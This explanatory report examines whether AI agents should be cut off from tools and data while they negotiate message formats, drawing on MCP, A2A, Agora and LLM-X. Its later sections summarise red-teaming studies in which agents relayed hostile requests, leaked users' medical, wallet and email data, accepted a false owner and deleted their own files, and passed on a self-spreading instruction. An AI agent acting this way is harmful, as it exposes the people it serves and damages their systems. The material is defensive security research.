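# Withholding tools and data from AI agents while they negotiate how to communicate

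## AI agents, their tools and the coordination phase

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools and acting on the results until it finishes a task. When two agents with different owners first meet, they may have to agree on how to exchange messages before either can do useful work. The agreement covers which fields a message contains, what each field means, which agent sends the first request and how to report a failure. One proposed precaution is to withhold databases, outside tools and the power to change records during this coordination phase, and to grant access only after a person or a program has checked the agreement. The reasoning is that agents need little private data to settle a message format and have no grounds yet for trusting each other. The drawbacks are delay and a risk that agents cut off from their own systems will agree on something those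 systems cannot handle.

### How an agent uses tools

A language model alone only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, a web request or a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system).

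The loop starts when a developer's application sends the model a user's request and a list of tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* specifies that each entry in the list has a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which formally defines the tool's arguments and their types. The model returns either an answer or a structured request to call a tool, such as "get_weather" with Paris as the location. The application runs the function and sends the output back with the conversation so far. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

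According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's code carries out the operation or, for a few tools such as web search, Anthropic's servers do. A developer can therefore withhold a tool without relying on the model not to request it, because a request has no effect unless some code carries it out.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the engineers' term for the software around the model. In this account, the model proposes actions, and the harness controls what the model sees and which proposals are carried out. The harness also writes much of the prompt. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, it assembles stored memories, user preferences and chat history before the model generates any text. An agent can therefore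 have private information without having called any tool, so blocking the customer database withholds little if the harness leaves the customer's budget in the prompt.

### Three kinds of access

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats tool use as the way an agent reads and writes data beyond its prompt. It helps here to distinguish between reading private data, calling outside tools, and writing data. OpenAI's guide includes sample tools for all three, which fetch a user's account details, look up the weather and issue refunds.

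A hotel's agent that can read private data can find out whether a room is free on the nights a guest wants, but it can also leak that data. *Maris* (2025), which concerns a system for enforcing privacy rules among cooperating agents, includes a test in which a hotel agent tries to collect sensitive booking information from a flight agent that may belong to another company. Whether a disclosure does harm depends on who receives it. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents with different owners carry out joint tasks, defines privacy harm as protected information reaching an owner or recipient without authorisation. By that standard, a traveller's budget may be fine to share with a companion on the same trip but harmful to share with the hotel.

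Outside tools supply fresh information, such as today's exchange rate, but the agent reads whatever they return. A web page can contain an instruction for agents to forward their guest lists to a certain address, and an agent that reads it may comply. This is prompt injection, where text that an agent reads as data makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because the loop puts the user's request, the tool results and everything else into one running list of messages. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text this way.

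Write permission is the right to change something outside the conversation, such as a file, a record or an account. An agent needs it to book a room, but can also use it to book the wrong room or cancel another guest's reservation, and those changes remain after the conversation ends.

The risks of giving an agent data and tools compound. An injected instruction to forward the guest list, for example, works only if the agent can both read the list and send it.

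### Two agents that have never met

Travel is a common example in this field, and a good one, because a single trip involves many businesses. A2A Project's *What is A2A* describes an assistant that plans an international trip with the help of separate agents for flights, hotels and local tours. This section uses a smaller version of that example.

A traveller asks an AI agent to book three nights in Lisbon. This travel agent can read the traveller's passport number, payment card and calendar, and it has the traveller's price limit of €180 a night. A hotel in Lisbon runs a booking agent. This hotel agent can read the room inventory and the price list, including the lowest rate the manager will accept, €150, and it can write reservations. Different companies run the two agents, possibly on different models. Each agent is the other's counterpart, and neither can see the other's files or instructions.

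The coordination phase is the opening period, when the two agents settle how they will communicate and divide the work. They might agree that the travel agent's request gives an arrival date and the number of nights and guests, that dates put the year first, that prices are in euros, and that the hotel agent answers with a particular code when it has no rooms. The execution phase is the later period, when they do the task. The hotel agent checks its inventory and quotes a rate, the travel agent accepts or makes a counter-offer, and finally one writes a reservation and the other pays.

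Existing work describes parts of this sequence under other names. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) defines a "handshake" as everything from first contact until the first agent can send a real task message with justified confidence that the counterpart can handle it. Varshney divides the handshake into finding the counterpart, learning what it can do, establishing identity and a session, and any final signal of readiness. These handshakes rely on descriptions the counterpart published in advance, and Varshney's measurements exclude live negotiation between models. The coordination phase includes that negotiation, which makes it closer to the procedure in the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), where agents negotiate a protocol, generate code to handle it and try the code together on test data before they begin formal communication. In the Agora system, presented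 in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), agents can also begin in ordinary language and move to a structured format once they have agreed on one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a published standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, is a published standard for connecting agents to each other.

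A2A and MCP are both widely used. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported support for A2A across the Google, Microsoft and Amazon clouds. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) counts both kinds of traffic as agent communication because each involves an agent. The precaution depends on distinguishing the two, since it roughly amounts to leaving the A2A connection open during coordination and closing the MCP connection.

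Sources differ on how far protocols control what an agent may do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes permission management among the things that protocols define. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a separate layer for controlling what agents execute, says that MCP, A2A and similar protocols check that a message is well formed and deliver it, and that what happens next depends on the receiving system. The two positions can be reconciled. A protocol can carry credentials that establish who may connect to the hotel's reservation system, but the harness or other software between the agent and its tools has to decide whether this agent should make this reservation now, before anyone has checked the agreement.

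### Form and substance

In the Lisbon example, the agents negotiate both the form of their messages (fields, units and error codes) and the substance of their agreement (the price and the dates). These two kinds of negotiation call for different access to tools and data.

A bargaining format in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) illustrates the difference between form and substance. The format travels inside A2A messages and allows three types of message: an offer, an acceptance, and a rejection that ends the talks. Every offer must state a task identifier, a turn number, the share of each disputed item that the sender proposes to keep, and the turn on which bargaining ends. Turn numbers must rise by one, and nobody can move the deadline after the task begins. These rules are all form, and an agent adds substance when it fills in a share, such as 0.6 for itself.

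To negotiate form, the hotel agent has to know that its reservation system stores rates per night and before tax, but it doesn't need the rates themselves. Its owner can put a fixed description of the system in the prompt without connecting the agent to the database. To negotiate substance, the hotel agent needs the inventory and price list to quote a sensible price, and the travel agent needs the budget and calendar to judge the quote. Without this data, they could only bargain with invented numbers. Withholding tools and data therefore makes sense only while the agents negotiate form, and negotiation over the rate belongs to the execution phase.

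The form of a message includes what its fields mean as well as how they are laid out. Suppose both agents accept a field called "rate" and the hotel agent fills in 170. If the hotel means €170 before tax and the travel agent takes it as the full price, every message will pass a format check, but the traveller will owe more than expected. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found much better support for delivering and structuring messages than for clarifying or verifying what they mean. Two agents that both use A2A may therefore still have a lot to settle, mostly about what their messages mean.

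The distinction between form and substance is useful but imperfect. A rule about deadlines looks like form, yet a short deadline favours whichever side would lose less by walking away. Agreeing on a format can also cause harm later. For example, the hotel agent might propose that every request include a mandatory field for the guest's maximum budget. In isolation the travel agent has no budget to reveal, so nothing leaks during coordination. But if it accepts the field, it has agreed to disclose the €180 figure once it gets its data back. Isolation does not prevent such an agreement, so the proposal adds a check before access returns.

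### Isolation, sandboxes and least privilege

Isolation means running an agent so that it cannot reach specified data, tools or networks, whatever it tries. The easiest safeguard, a line in the prompt telling the travel agent to leave the payment card alone, does not meet this definition because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, later text can override it. They treat the model as wholly untrusted because they see little prospect of making language models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future. On that view, the software around the model has to provide the protection.

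A sandbox is the restricted computing environment that enforces isolation. It might give the agent only an empty folder instead of the company's files, block all network traffic except the channel to the counterpart, and contain no passwords or access keys. A sandbox protects data only if it blocks every route to that data. If the hotel agent loses its database tool but keeps an unrestricted shell that can open a file containing the database password, it can still reach the guest records.

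An agent must read its counterpart's messages to negotiate, and those messages can carry prompt injections. Withholding tools and data does not block an injection, but it limits what the agent can do after one succeeds. For example, a travel-booking agent that follows a hostile instruction during coordination can still agree to a bad format, but it cannot send a card number it has not been given.

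The case for treating the two phases differently rests on least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the access its current task needs. Pirch and colleagues apply it to agents: an add-on that reports the weather does not need the user's private email, and one that fills in spreadsheets does not need an unrestricted shell. Permissions in real systems are often coarser than that. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes access tokens meant for one specific kind of reading that also open unrelated data. Under least privilege, access should change when the task changes, so the Lisbon agents should have almost none while they draft a message format and much more once they start booking.

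Withholding tools and data during coordination is a proposal that combines existing techniques, and no established standard sets out how to do it. The sandbox and the rule of least privilege come from operating systems, tool interfaces let developers offer a model fewer functions, and the Agent Network Protocol provides a precedent for testing a negotiated protocol before using it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* lists how to enforce a minimum level of security during negotiation as a problem that researchers have not yet explored. Much of the evidence on whether the precaution would work, and what drawbacks it would have, is therefore indirect and comes from tests of agent networks, permission systems, and modes in which a single agent must plan before it may act.

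## How agents agree on a way to communicate

Designs for agent communication differ in how much they let the agents decide. In some, two agents begin in ordinary language and write their own message format. In others, a developer publishes the format in advance, and any agent that uses the service must follow it. Withholding tools and data during the coordination phase makes sense only if the agents have something to decide, so the case for it depends partly on which kind of design people use.

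### How Agora works

Agora, which Marro and colleagues presented in 2024, is an early and fully worked-out design in which agents write their own formats. Ordinary language lets two agents discuss anything, but every message requires a call to a language model, which costs money, and the model may misread an ambiguous sentence. Fixed formats are cheap and precise, but a programmer has to write code for each one. Agora therefore uses human-written standards for the most common exchanges, formats agreed between the agents for other recurring exchanges, and ordinary language for the rest.

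In the smaller of the paper's two demonstrations, an agent named Alice manages bookings for a company that runs guided tours of London, and warns customers if heavy rain is forecast for their date. A second agent, Bob, provides forecasts from a database. The two run on different models, Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o. At first, Alice asks in ordinary language for the weather in London on 27 September 2024. Bob's model queries the database and replies that the day will be rainy, at 11 degrees Celsius, with 12 mm of precipitation.

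When these exchanges become frequent, the agents look for a more efficient way to communicate. Alice first checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol. An Agora agent can publish a list of the protocols it supports, so a newcomer may find one that both sides know and skip the negotiation. Here Alice finds none and proposes that they write one.

The negotiation produces a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format with everything another agent needs to implement it. Agora has no central registry to name these documents, so each document's name is its SHA1 hash, a short string of characters computed from its text. Changing a word of the document changes the hash, so two agents that cite the same hash can check that they hold the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way.

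From then on, every request has three fields:

- `protocolHash` holds the hash of the protocol document, or nothing if the message is in ordinary language.
- `protocolSources` lists the addresses from which the receiver can download the document.
- `body` holds the request itself, written in the agreed format.

If Bob lacks the document, it downloads a copy and checks the hash. If it cannot use the protocol, it replies with the status "rejected". Otherwise it returns an answer with the status "success" or "failure".

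Each side then decides for itself whether to write a routine, which is ordinary code that handles the agreed messages without calling the model. A weather service that answers thousands of requests a day has good reason to write one, while a client that asks once a month can let its model fill in the fields. If a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents can return to ordinary language and let their models take over again.

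The larger demonstration had 100 agents. In it, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 servers that offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food delivery. Simple counters determined when an assistant stopped using ordinary language:

- After 3 exchanges with the same server about the same type of task, the assistant looked for a suitable protocol, either on the server or in a shared protocol database.
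- If it found none, it carried on in ordinary language until the fifth exchange and then opened a negotiation. It submitted the finished document to the database, where other agents could find it.
- Each server kept its own count of ordinary-language exchanges with all assistants combined. At 10 it asked whichever assistant it was dealing with to negotiate, and then reset the count.

Marro and colleagues chose these thresholds for the demonstration, and Agora's specification does not set them. The shared database lets two agents that have never communicated use a format that others negotiated. In a mature network of this kind, most first exchanges might involve no negotiation.

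### The weather negotiation

Marro and colleagues printed the whole negotiation between Alice and Bob, which took three messages.

Alice first asks for a service that accepts a date and a location and returns the expected weather condition, temperature and precipitation. It then proposes that the protocol be simple and unambiguous and specify the exact format of each message, and that the agents ignore how the messages will be sent. It also suggests using JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and names two fields for the request and three for the reply.

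Bob accepts the structure and supplies most of the detail. It specifies the order of year, month and day, makes temperature and precipitation numbers, gives their units, and limits the weather condition to four values. It also adds a worked example for New York. Alice agrees and writes out the final document under the title "Weather Forecast Query Protocol". The agreed format is short:

| Message | Field | Content |
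|---|---|---|
| Request | `date` | Text in the form YYYY-MM-DD |
| Request | `location` | Text |
| Reply | `temperature` | Number, in degrees Celsius |
| Reply | `precipitation` | Number, in millimetres |
| Reply | `weatherCondition` | "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy" |

Bob's additions are the valuable part because they remove ambiguities that would cause silent errors, such as a temperature sent in Fahrenheit. But the document still does not specify whether "temperature" means the day's high, low or average. Bob's example pairs 5 mm of precipitation with "cloudy", so if Alice's routine warned customers only when the condition was "rainy", it would miss a wet day. The agents also did not agree on a reply for a town that the database does not cover, which leaves Bob with only Agora's general "failure" status. These gaps are minor in a weather service, but similar ones in a hotel booking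 could leave the price or the cancellation terms unclear.

### What access each step needed

The steps of the weather example need very different access:

| Step | Alice (tours) | Bob (weather) |
|---|---|---|
| First questions in ordinary language | Booking dates | Read access to the forecast database |
| Looking for an existing protocol | Bob's published list | None |
| Negotiating the format | None | None, but Bob had to know what the database could return |
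| Fetching the protocol document | A connection to wherever the document is stored | The same |
| Writing a routine | A description of its own booking system | A description of its database tool |
| Running the routine | Booking dates | Read access to the forecast database |
| Returning to ordinary language after a failure | Booking dates | Read access to the forecast database |

Negotiation is the step best suited to isolating agents from tools and data. Neither agent called a tool or looked up a record in the printed exchange, so withholding tools and data would probably have changed nothing. But this was one friendly conversation about a very simple service, and negotiating harder formats may not go as smoothly.

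Bob did need to know some things about its own system, because it could offer millimetres and four weather conditions only if the database could supply them. The transcript does not show where Bob got this information. In Agora's design, human programmers give each agent an overview of its tools, and a note listing the database's fields, units and permitted values would have been enough. Without such a note, the model would have to guess. If it guessed four conditions and the database also contained "fog", the agents would agree on a format that could not express some of Bob's forecasts, and they would discover the error only when a customer booked a foggy day.

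Fetching the document carries some risk, because the receiver has to make a web request to an address the sender supplied and then pass the downloaded text to its model. An isolated agent could not do this itself, so its harness would have to fetch the document and check the hash.

Agora also differs from the proposed precaution, under which agents negotiate before they use their data. Bob answered real questions from its database before it agreed on any format, and the assistants in the larger demonstration had at least a few real exchanges with a server before negotiating. If Bob's owner had withheld the database until the agents had agreed on a format, Bob could not have answered the early questions. Those questions also showed which requests came up often enough to justify a format. Isolated agents would have to negotiate without that experience, and might spend effort on a format they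 use once.

In the larger demonstration, the servers had database tools, tools that imitated actions such as sending a taxi, and tools that opened a channel to another server. Marro and colleagues do not describe removing these tools during negotiations. The databases held dummy data or were empty, and none of the agents were hostile. The demonstration is good evidence that language models can negotiate working formats, but it did not test whether they can do so safely while connected to valuable systems.

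After the negotiation, Bob's routine reads the date and location and queries the database without passing either input to the model. Ordinary code can't be misled by instructions hidden in the location field the way a model might be, although badly written code has other weaknesses. But the model wrote the routine, and a mistake in it will recur on every call, so a later check would need to cover the routine as well as the document.

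This protection is weaker when the agents return to ordinary language during the execution phase, because Bob's model has its database back by then. A hostile agent may be able to force that return by sending a request that makes the routine fail, and could then talk to the model directly. Isolating the model during the first negotiation would not prevent this, so an owner would have to withhold access again whenever the agents reopened the discussion.

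### A2A: published descriptions

The two widely used standards, A2A and MCP, leave much less for the agents to decide. Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists who runs the agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes how a client uses the card. The client downloads it from a fixed location on the agent's website or gets it from a registry. The card lists the connection types the agent supports in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. The client states its A2A version on every request, and the agent returns an error if it does not support that version.

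Neither side makes a counter-proposal at any point in this process. Ghumare describes it as "a published list plus a header, not content negotiation".

The card also lists the agent's skills, but it describes them loosely. The data definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* give each skill a name, a description, keywords, example requests and the media types it accepts, such as plain text or JSON, but no field for the structure of a request. A message may contain a "data" part, which can hold any JSON value. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among the standard's goals, but this negotiation is about whether to exchange text, files or structured data.

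The Lisbon hotel's card could therefore advertise a skill called "book a room", with the example "a double room for three nights in March", and state that it accepts JSON. The travel agent would learn that it can send structured data, but not what to call the arrival date or whether the rate includes tax. The hotel could put these details in the written description or declare an extension, a published addition to the standard that it can require its clients to follow. If it does neither, the agents have to work out the details in conversation.

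A2A has no separate phase for negotiating how to communicate. A task can enter an "input required" state, so a hotel agent that receives an unclear request can pause the task and ask what the travel agent meant. By then the task is under way, and the hotel agent probably has its inventory and price list open. Agents using A2A therefore negotiate in small pieces during the execution phase, and a rule that applies only to first contact would miss these exchanges.

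### MCP: no opening exchange since July 2026

An MCP connection used to begin with a handshake. The client sent an "initialize" request with its protocol version, its name and the optional features it supported. The server replied with a session identifier, which the client included in every later message. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, retired the handshake and the session in the version dated 28 July 2026.

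In the Model Context Protocol, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and features. Under the current versioning rules, the server accepts or rejects every request independently. If it does not support the client's version, its error message lists the versions it does support. A client can call a function named `server/discover` to get more information before it starts. Every server must offer this function, but no client has to use it, so the first message between a client and a server can be a tool call.

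Even the old handshake settled only versions and optional features. The server's developer decides what each tool accepts and returns, and specifies this in a schema. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) allows more detailed schemas than before, with alternatives and conditions. A flight-booking tool could, for example, require a second date only for return tickets. The client can either use the tool as described or not use it.

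Under the old version, a developer might have treated the end of the handshake as a natural point to check the agents' agreement and grant access to the withheld tools and data. The current version has no such point, so software that withholds tools has to keep its own record of whether the agreement has passed the check, and consult that record on every call. The current version does make checking calls easier in one respect. Each web request must name the operation and the tool in its headers, so a gateway can refuse a call without examining the rest of the message.

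### LLM-X: fixed forms for bargaining

A2A and MCP don't specify the content of a negotiation. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes a system that also specifies the form of the bargaining. The system is based on the Contract Net, an older scheme for sharing out tasks among programs. One agent issues a call for proposals with a deadline, and the others reply with offers. The first agent then accepts or rejects each offer, and acknowledgements confirm that the messages arrived.

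Every message has an envelope that lists the sender, the recipients, the sender's capabilities, the consent given and how long the message remains valid. The envelope contains a typed payload, such as an offer with a value, a time and any conditions. A gateway checks the sender's identity and compares the message with its schema before delivering it, so a malformed offer never reaches the other agent. A separate component applies a policy on how long the first agent waits before it chooses.

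In the Lisbon example, an exchange like this would specify in advance that the hotel must reply with an offer and what an offer contains. The agents could then start negotiating the price immediately, and they need their data for that. When a system fixes more in advance, its agents spend less time in a phase where withholding tools and data is harmless.

The evidence for LLM-X is limited. Lorenzoni and colleagues ran it with up to 12 agents and for up to 12 hours, and message delays stayed at a few milliseconds. The agents were scripted Python programs that did not call language models. In the two-minute runs under the strictest policy, which collects every offer before deciding, the agents recorded no acceptances. The tests show that the system can carry and check messages at a steady rate, but not whether language models would fill in the forms correctly or use them to reach good agreements.

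### How much negotiation remains

Few protocols let agents invent a format. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols by how flexible their message formats are. Two of them, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate a new format while they are running. Five, including A2A and MCP, let agents choose among predefined formats, and the other two offer a single format. Sander and colleagues describe Agora as not ready for production use. They chose their sample in mid-2025. One of the nine, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, has since merged into A2A, in August 2025, according to Ghumare.

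Sander and colleagues expect agents to keep using fixed formats for tool calls and negotiated ones for long, complex exchanges with each other, though they acknowledge that negotiation adds cost and delay. Developers who can publish a good schema have little reason to let two models draft one. Negotiation is more useful where no schema exists, for example when a small hotel deals with a travel agent from another country and neither has heard of the other's software.

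Agents may also reach agreement nearly as often without a fixed format. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* compared bargaining in free conversation with bargaining in a fixed format, using two models and 30 trials per condition. Every negotiation in the fixed format succeeded. In free conversation, about 97% succeeded with one model and 93% with the other, or one and two failures out of 30. These agents were dividing items between them, not designing a message format, so the result bears only indirectly on the coordination phase, but it suggests that capable models can often reach a deal without much structure. The stronger reasons for a fixed format are that software can check it and that it takes less processing.

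Open negotiation over message formats is now mostly confined to research systems. Agents using A2A still have scattered questions about meaning, which they raise in ordinary language while they work. No one seems to have published a count of how often this happens. The standard has no separate coordination phase for settling such questions, so an owner who wanted to isolate agents while they did so would have to create one. For the Lisbon booking, the travel agent could open a preliminary A2A task that covers only dates, taxes and error codes, and both owners could withhold tools and data until it ends.

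## What goes wrong when agents negotiate with full access

The simplest way to handle the Lisbon booking would be to leave everything connected from the first message. The hotel agent would then have its guest records and reservation system open while it discussed date formats with a stranger, and the travel agent would have the passport number and the payment card. The argument against this has four steps:

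1. The counterpart's messages are untrusted text, because the agent's owner did not write them and cannot tell who influenced them.
2. Language models sometimes obey instructions in untrusted text.
3. When a model obeys a hostile instruction, it can do only as much harm as its access allows.
4. An agent should therefore have the least access when its owner knows least about the counterpart, which is at first contact.

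Researchers have tested only parts of this argument. Their agents mostly planned trips, scheduled meetings or did office work, with their tools available throughout. None of these studies compared isolated agents with connected ones while they negotiated a message format. The results give good support to the claims about untrusted text and obedience. The claim about limited harm has important exceptions, and the conclusion about first contact needs a better justification than that the owner doesn't know the counterpart.

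### Honest agents can carry hostile messages

An honest agent can pass on a request that began with someone else. This can happen even with a hotel chain's agent, which a traveller might reasonably trust because the chain has a reputation to protect. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human and could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models.

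In one test, the attacker sent a single message to an agent, which then approached a second agent on the attacker's behalf. This go-between wrote its own friendly questions, so the second agent saw no sign of the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed all of it back to the attacker. The go-between's owner did not know about this.

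Asking other agents for confirmation did not reliably protect against attacks. When the attacker controlled three accounts that vouched for one another, many agents did what those accounts asked. One handed over a summary of its private conversations with five other agents, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one of them replied "a chorus is not a credential". A travel agent that checks a hotel's references would face the same problem if the hotel had supplied the names.

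Agents can also mistake who is writing to them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week exercise in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a handful of agents that had email accounts, stored files and a shell. One researcher posed as an agent's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account did not match and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier attempt, accepted the false identity, and deleted the files that held its memory and configuration. Two agents that have never met are in a similar position, since neither has any history to check a claim against.

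Stronger proof of identity would have stopped the impersonation but not the attack through a go-between, because someone can still influence what the hotel agent writes even when a signed credential establishes that the Lisbon hotel runs it. Microsoft Research therefore recommends training models to treat all messages from other agents as untrusted input.

### How often models comply

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent asked it to. The paper attributes this to the models' implicit trust in other agents, combined with access to a terminal. The result does not mean that every attempt on every model would succeed.

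*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measured attack success per attempt in a setting close to the Lisbon example. An assistant that can read a user's emails, calendar and financial records talks to an outside service agent about a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package. The outside agent offers real options but also tries to extract private details or steer the assistant into harmful actions. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 864 attacks, of which 611 target privacy and 253 target security. The security attacks include cancelling the user's appointments, sending damaging emails in the user's name and selling unwanted extras.

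The results for travel planning varied widely between models. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieved their goal, and the last column gives the share of the required plan that the assistant completed during the privacy tests:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
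| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

Models that completed more of the plan generally leaked more. An assistant that readily answers questions gets better recommendations, but it also answers questions it should not. Claude Sonnet 4 refused most harmful actions but leaked private details in more than half of the privacy attacks, so resisting one kind of attack is little evidence that a model will resist the other.

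Attacks succeeded most often when they sought the details of something the agent had to share in general terms. For example, a house-hunting assistant should tell an estate agent that its user needs room for visiting family, but not that one partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. In the property and insurance tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away the exact details in 91% to 94% of these attacks. Attacks on information unrelated to the task succeeded in 58% to 72% of cases.

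An isolated assistant would have had none of these details to reveal while negotiating message formats. But the benchmark's conversations are about the tasks themselves, so isolation would only delay most of these attacks until the execution phase. The assistant would then need some other protection, such as the filters between agents that *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) proposes.

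The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models may resist attacks better. Microsoft Research reports that prompt injections that worked on several smaller models in a simulated marketplace had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that even GPT-5 struggled in the network tests, and suggests that networks are harder to defend than marketplaces. But the two results come from different models as well as different settings, so either or both could explain the difference.

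### Planning before acting

If an agent decides what it will do before it reads anything hostile, an injected instruction should have less influence. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* using GrantBox, a sandbox that connects agents to real services. Its 122 tools manage cloud servers, databases, email, files and other systems. The researchers gave agents 100 ordinary requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and planted hostile instructions in the outside content the agents read. The goals of these instructions included stealing or destroying data and disrupting servers.

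Four models each faced 500 attack attempts in each of two modes. In the first, the agent chose each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. In the second, it planned the whole sequence of calls before starting. The attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases against agents that acted as they went and 79.05% against agents that planned first. Planning lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 19 for GPT-5 and 9 for Qwen3-Max, but raised it from 85.8% to 87.8% for DeepSeek-v3.

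Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plan helps an agent recognise instructions that do not belong to its task. Having a plan is a real improvement for three of the models, but it still fails about four times in five, so it is not enough on its own. The test used carefully written attacks and no additional defences, so the rates reflect a bad case rather than typical use.

GrantBox is only indirect evidence about the coordination phase. Its planning agents kept all their tools throughout, so the improvement came from having a plan, not from losing access. They also wrote their plans before encountering the hostile text. Agents that negotiate a protocol write the plan with their counterpart, who can put something harmful into it, so planning might help less in a negotiation than it did in GrantBox.

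### Terrarium's mixed results

An experiment that did include a planning phase between agents gave more mixed results. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment in which agents coordinate through shared message boards. In its attack experiments, ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, had to schedule 15 meetings. Each agent knew only its own preferred times. The agents first discussed the schedule on the boards and then booked the meetings, with different tools available in each phase.

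The researchers scored each schedule by how well it suited everyone, and then ran four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting private details from an agent | 100% accuracy |
| Flooding an agent with text until it failed | Succeeded in all 30 runs |
| One hostile agent among the ten | Score fell from 81.8 to 81.7 |
| Tampering with messages once, twice or three times | Score fell from 81.8 to 80.8, 80.6 and 79.1 |

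In the privacy test, one agent learned private details from a second agent, and a third agent then tried to extract them. The first agent revealed them even though its system prompt told it not to reveal private information about anyone else, and a language model acting as judge rated the extracted details fully accurate. This shows why an instruction in the prompt does not count as isolation.

Flooding works because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation exceeded that limit, the agent's request to the model failed with an error. The attack cost a fraction of what the agents spent on scheduling.

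The attempts to spoil the schedule had much less effect. Scores varied between runs by several points in either direction, so a fall of 2.7 points after three rounds of tampering is small. Nakamura and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but elsewhere they conclude that one hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system. A fall of 0.1 points does not support that conclusion. The agents were good at reaching a workable schedule even when some messages were false, but they kept secrets poorly while doing so.

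Taking away tools would not have stopped either of the successful attacks, because the private details were already in the agent's conversation. Keeping them out of the conversation would have worked. That is possible when agents negotiate a format, but not when they have to compare calendars. Flooding would affect an isolated agent just as badly. The remedy is for the harness to limit the length and number of messages.

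Checking an agreement before granting access can miss private data that leaked during the negotiation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 68.8% of the channels between agents leaked, and audits that looked only at the final output missed 41.7% of violations. If the travel agent reveals a passport number while discussing date formats, the finished protocol document won't show it. A checker would have to read the whole exchange, or the owner would have to ensure beforehand that the agent didn't have the number.

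### How access limits the harm

*Agents That Know Too Much* notes that agents commonly hold broader permissions than any single task requires, contrary to the principle of least privilege. An attacker who sends an agent a hostile message can then try to exploit the extra permissions.

A self-spreading message in Microsoft Research's network tests shows how access determines harm. The attacker sent it to just one agent, and it reached all six agents in the test group without further action from the attacker. Each agent retrieved private data about its owner's wallet, disclosed it, and passed the instructions to another agent. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

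The agents used only ordinary platform features: the wallet, the directory of other agents and private messages. Without the wallet tool, the message might still have spread, but it would have carried no wallet data. Without the directory and an open channel to other agents, it would probably have stopped at the first agent. Two isolated agents connected only to each other would have had neither the data nor anyone else to send it to.

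*Agents of Chaos* has similar examples with higher stakes. A researcher with no authority over an agent obtained a list of 124 emails from it, and then the full text of nine of them. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number when asked directly, but forwarded the whole email that contained it. The model's caution depended on how the request looked. An agent without access to the mailbox could not have forwarded any emails.

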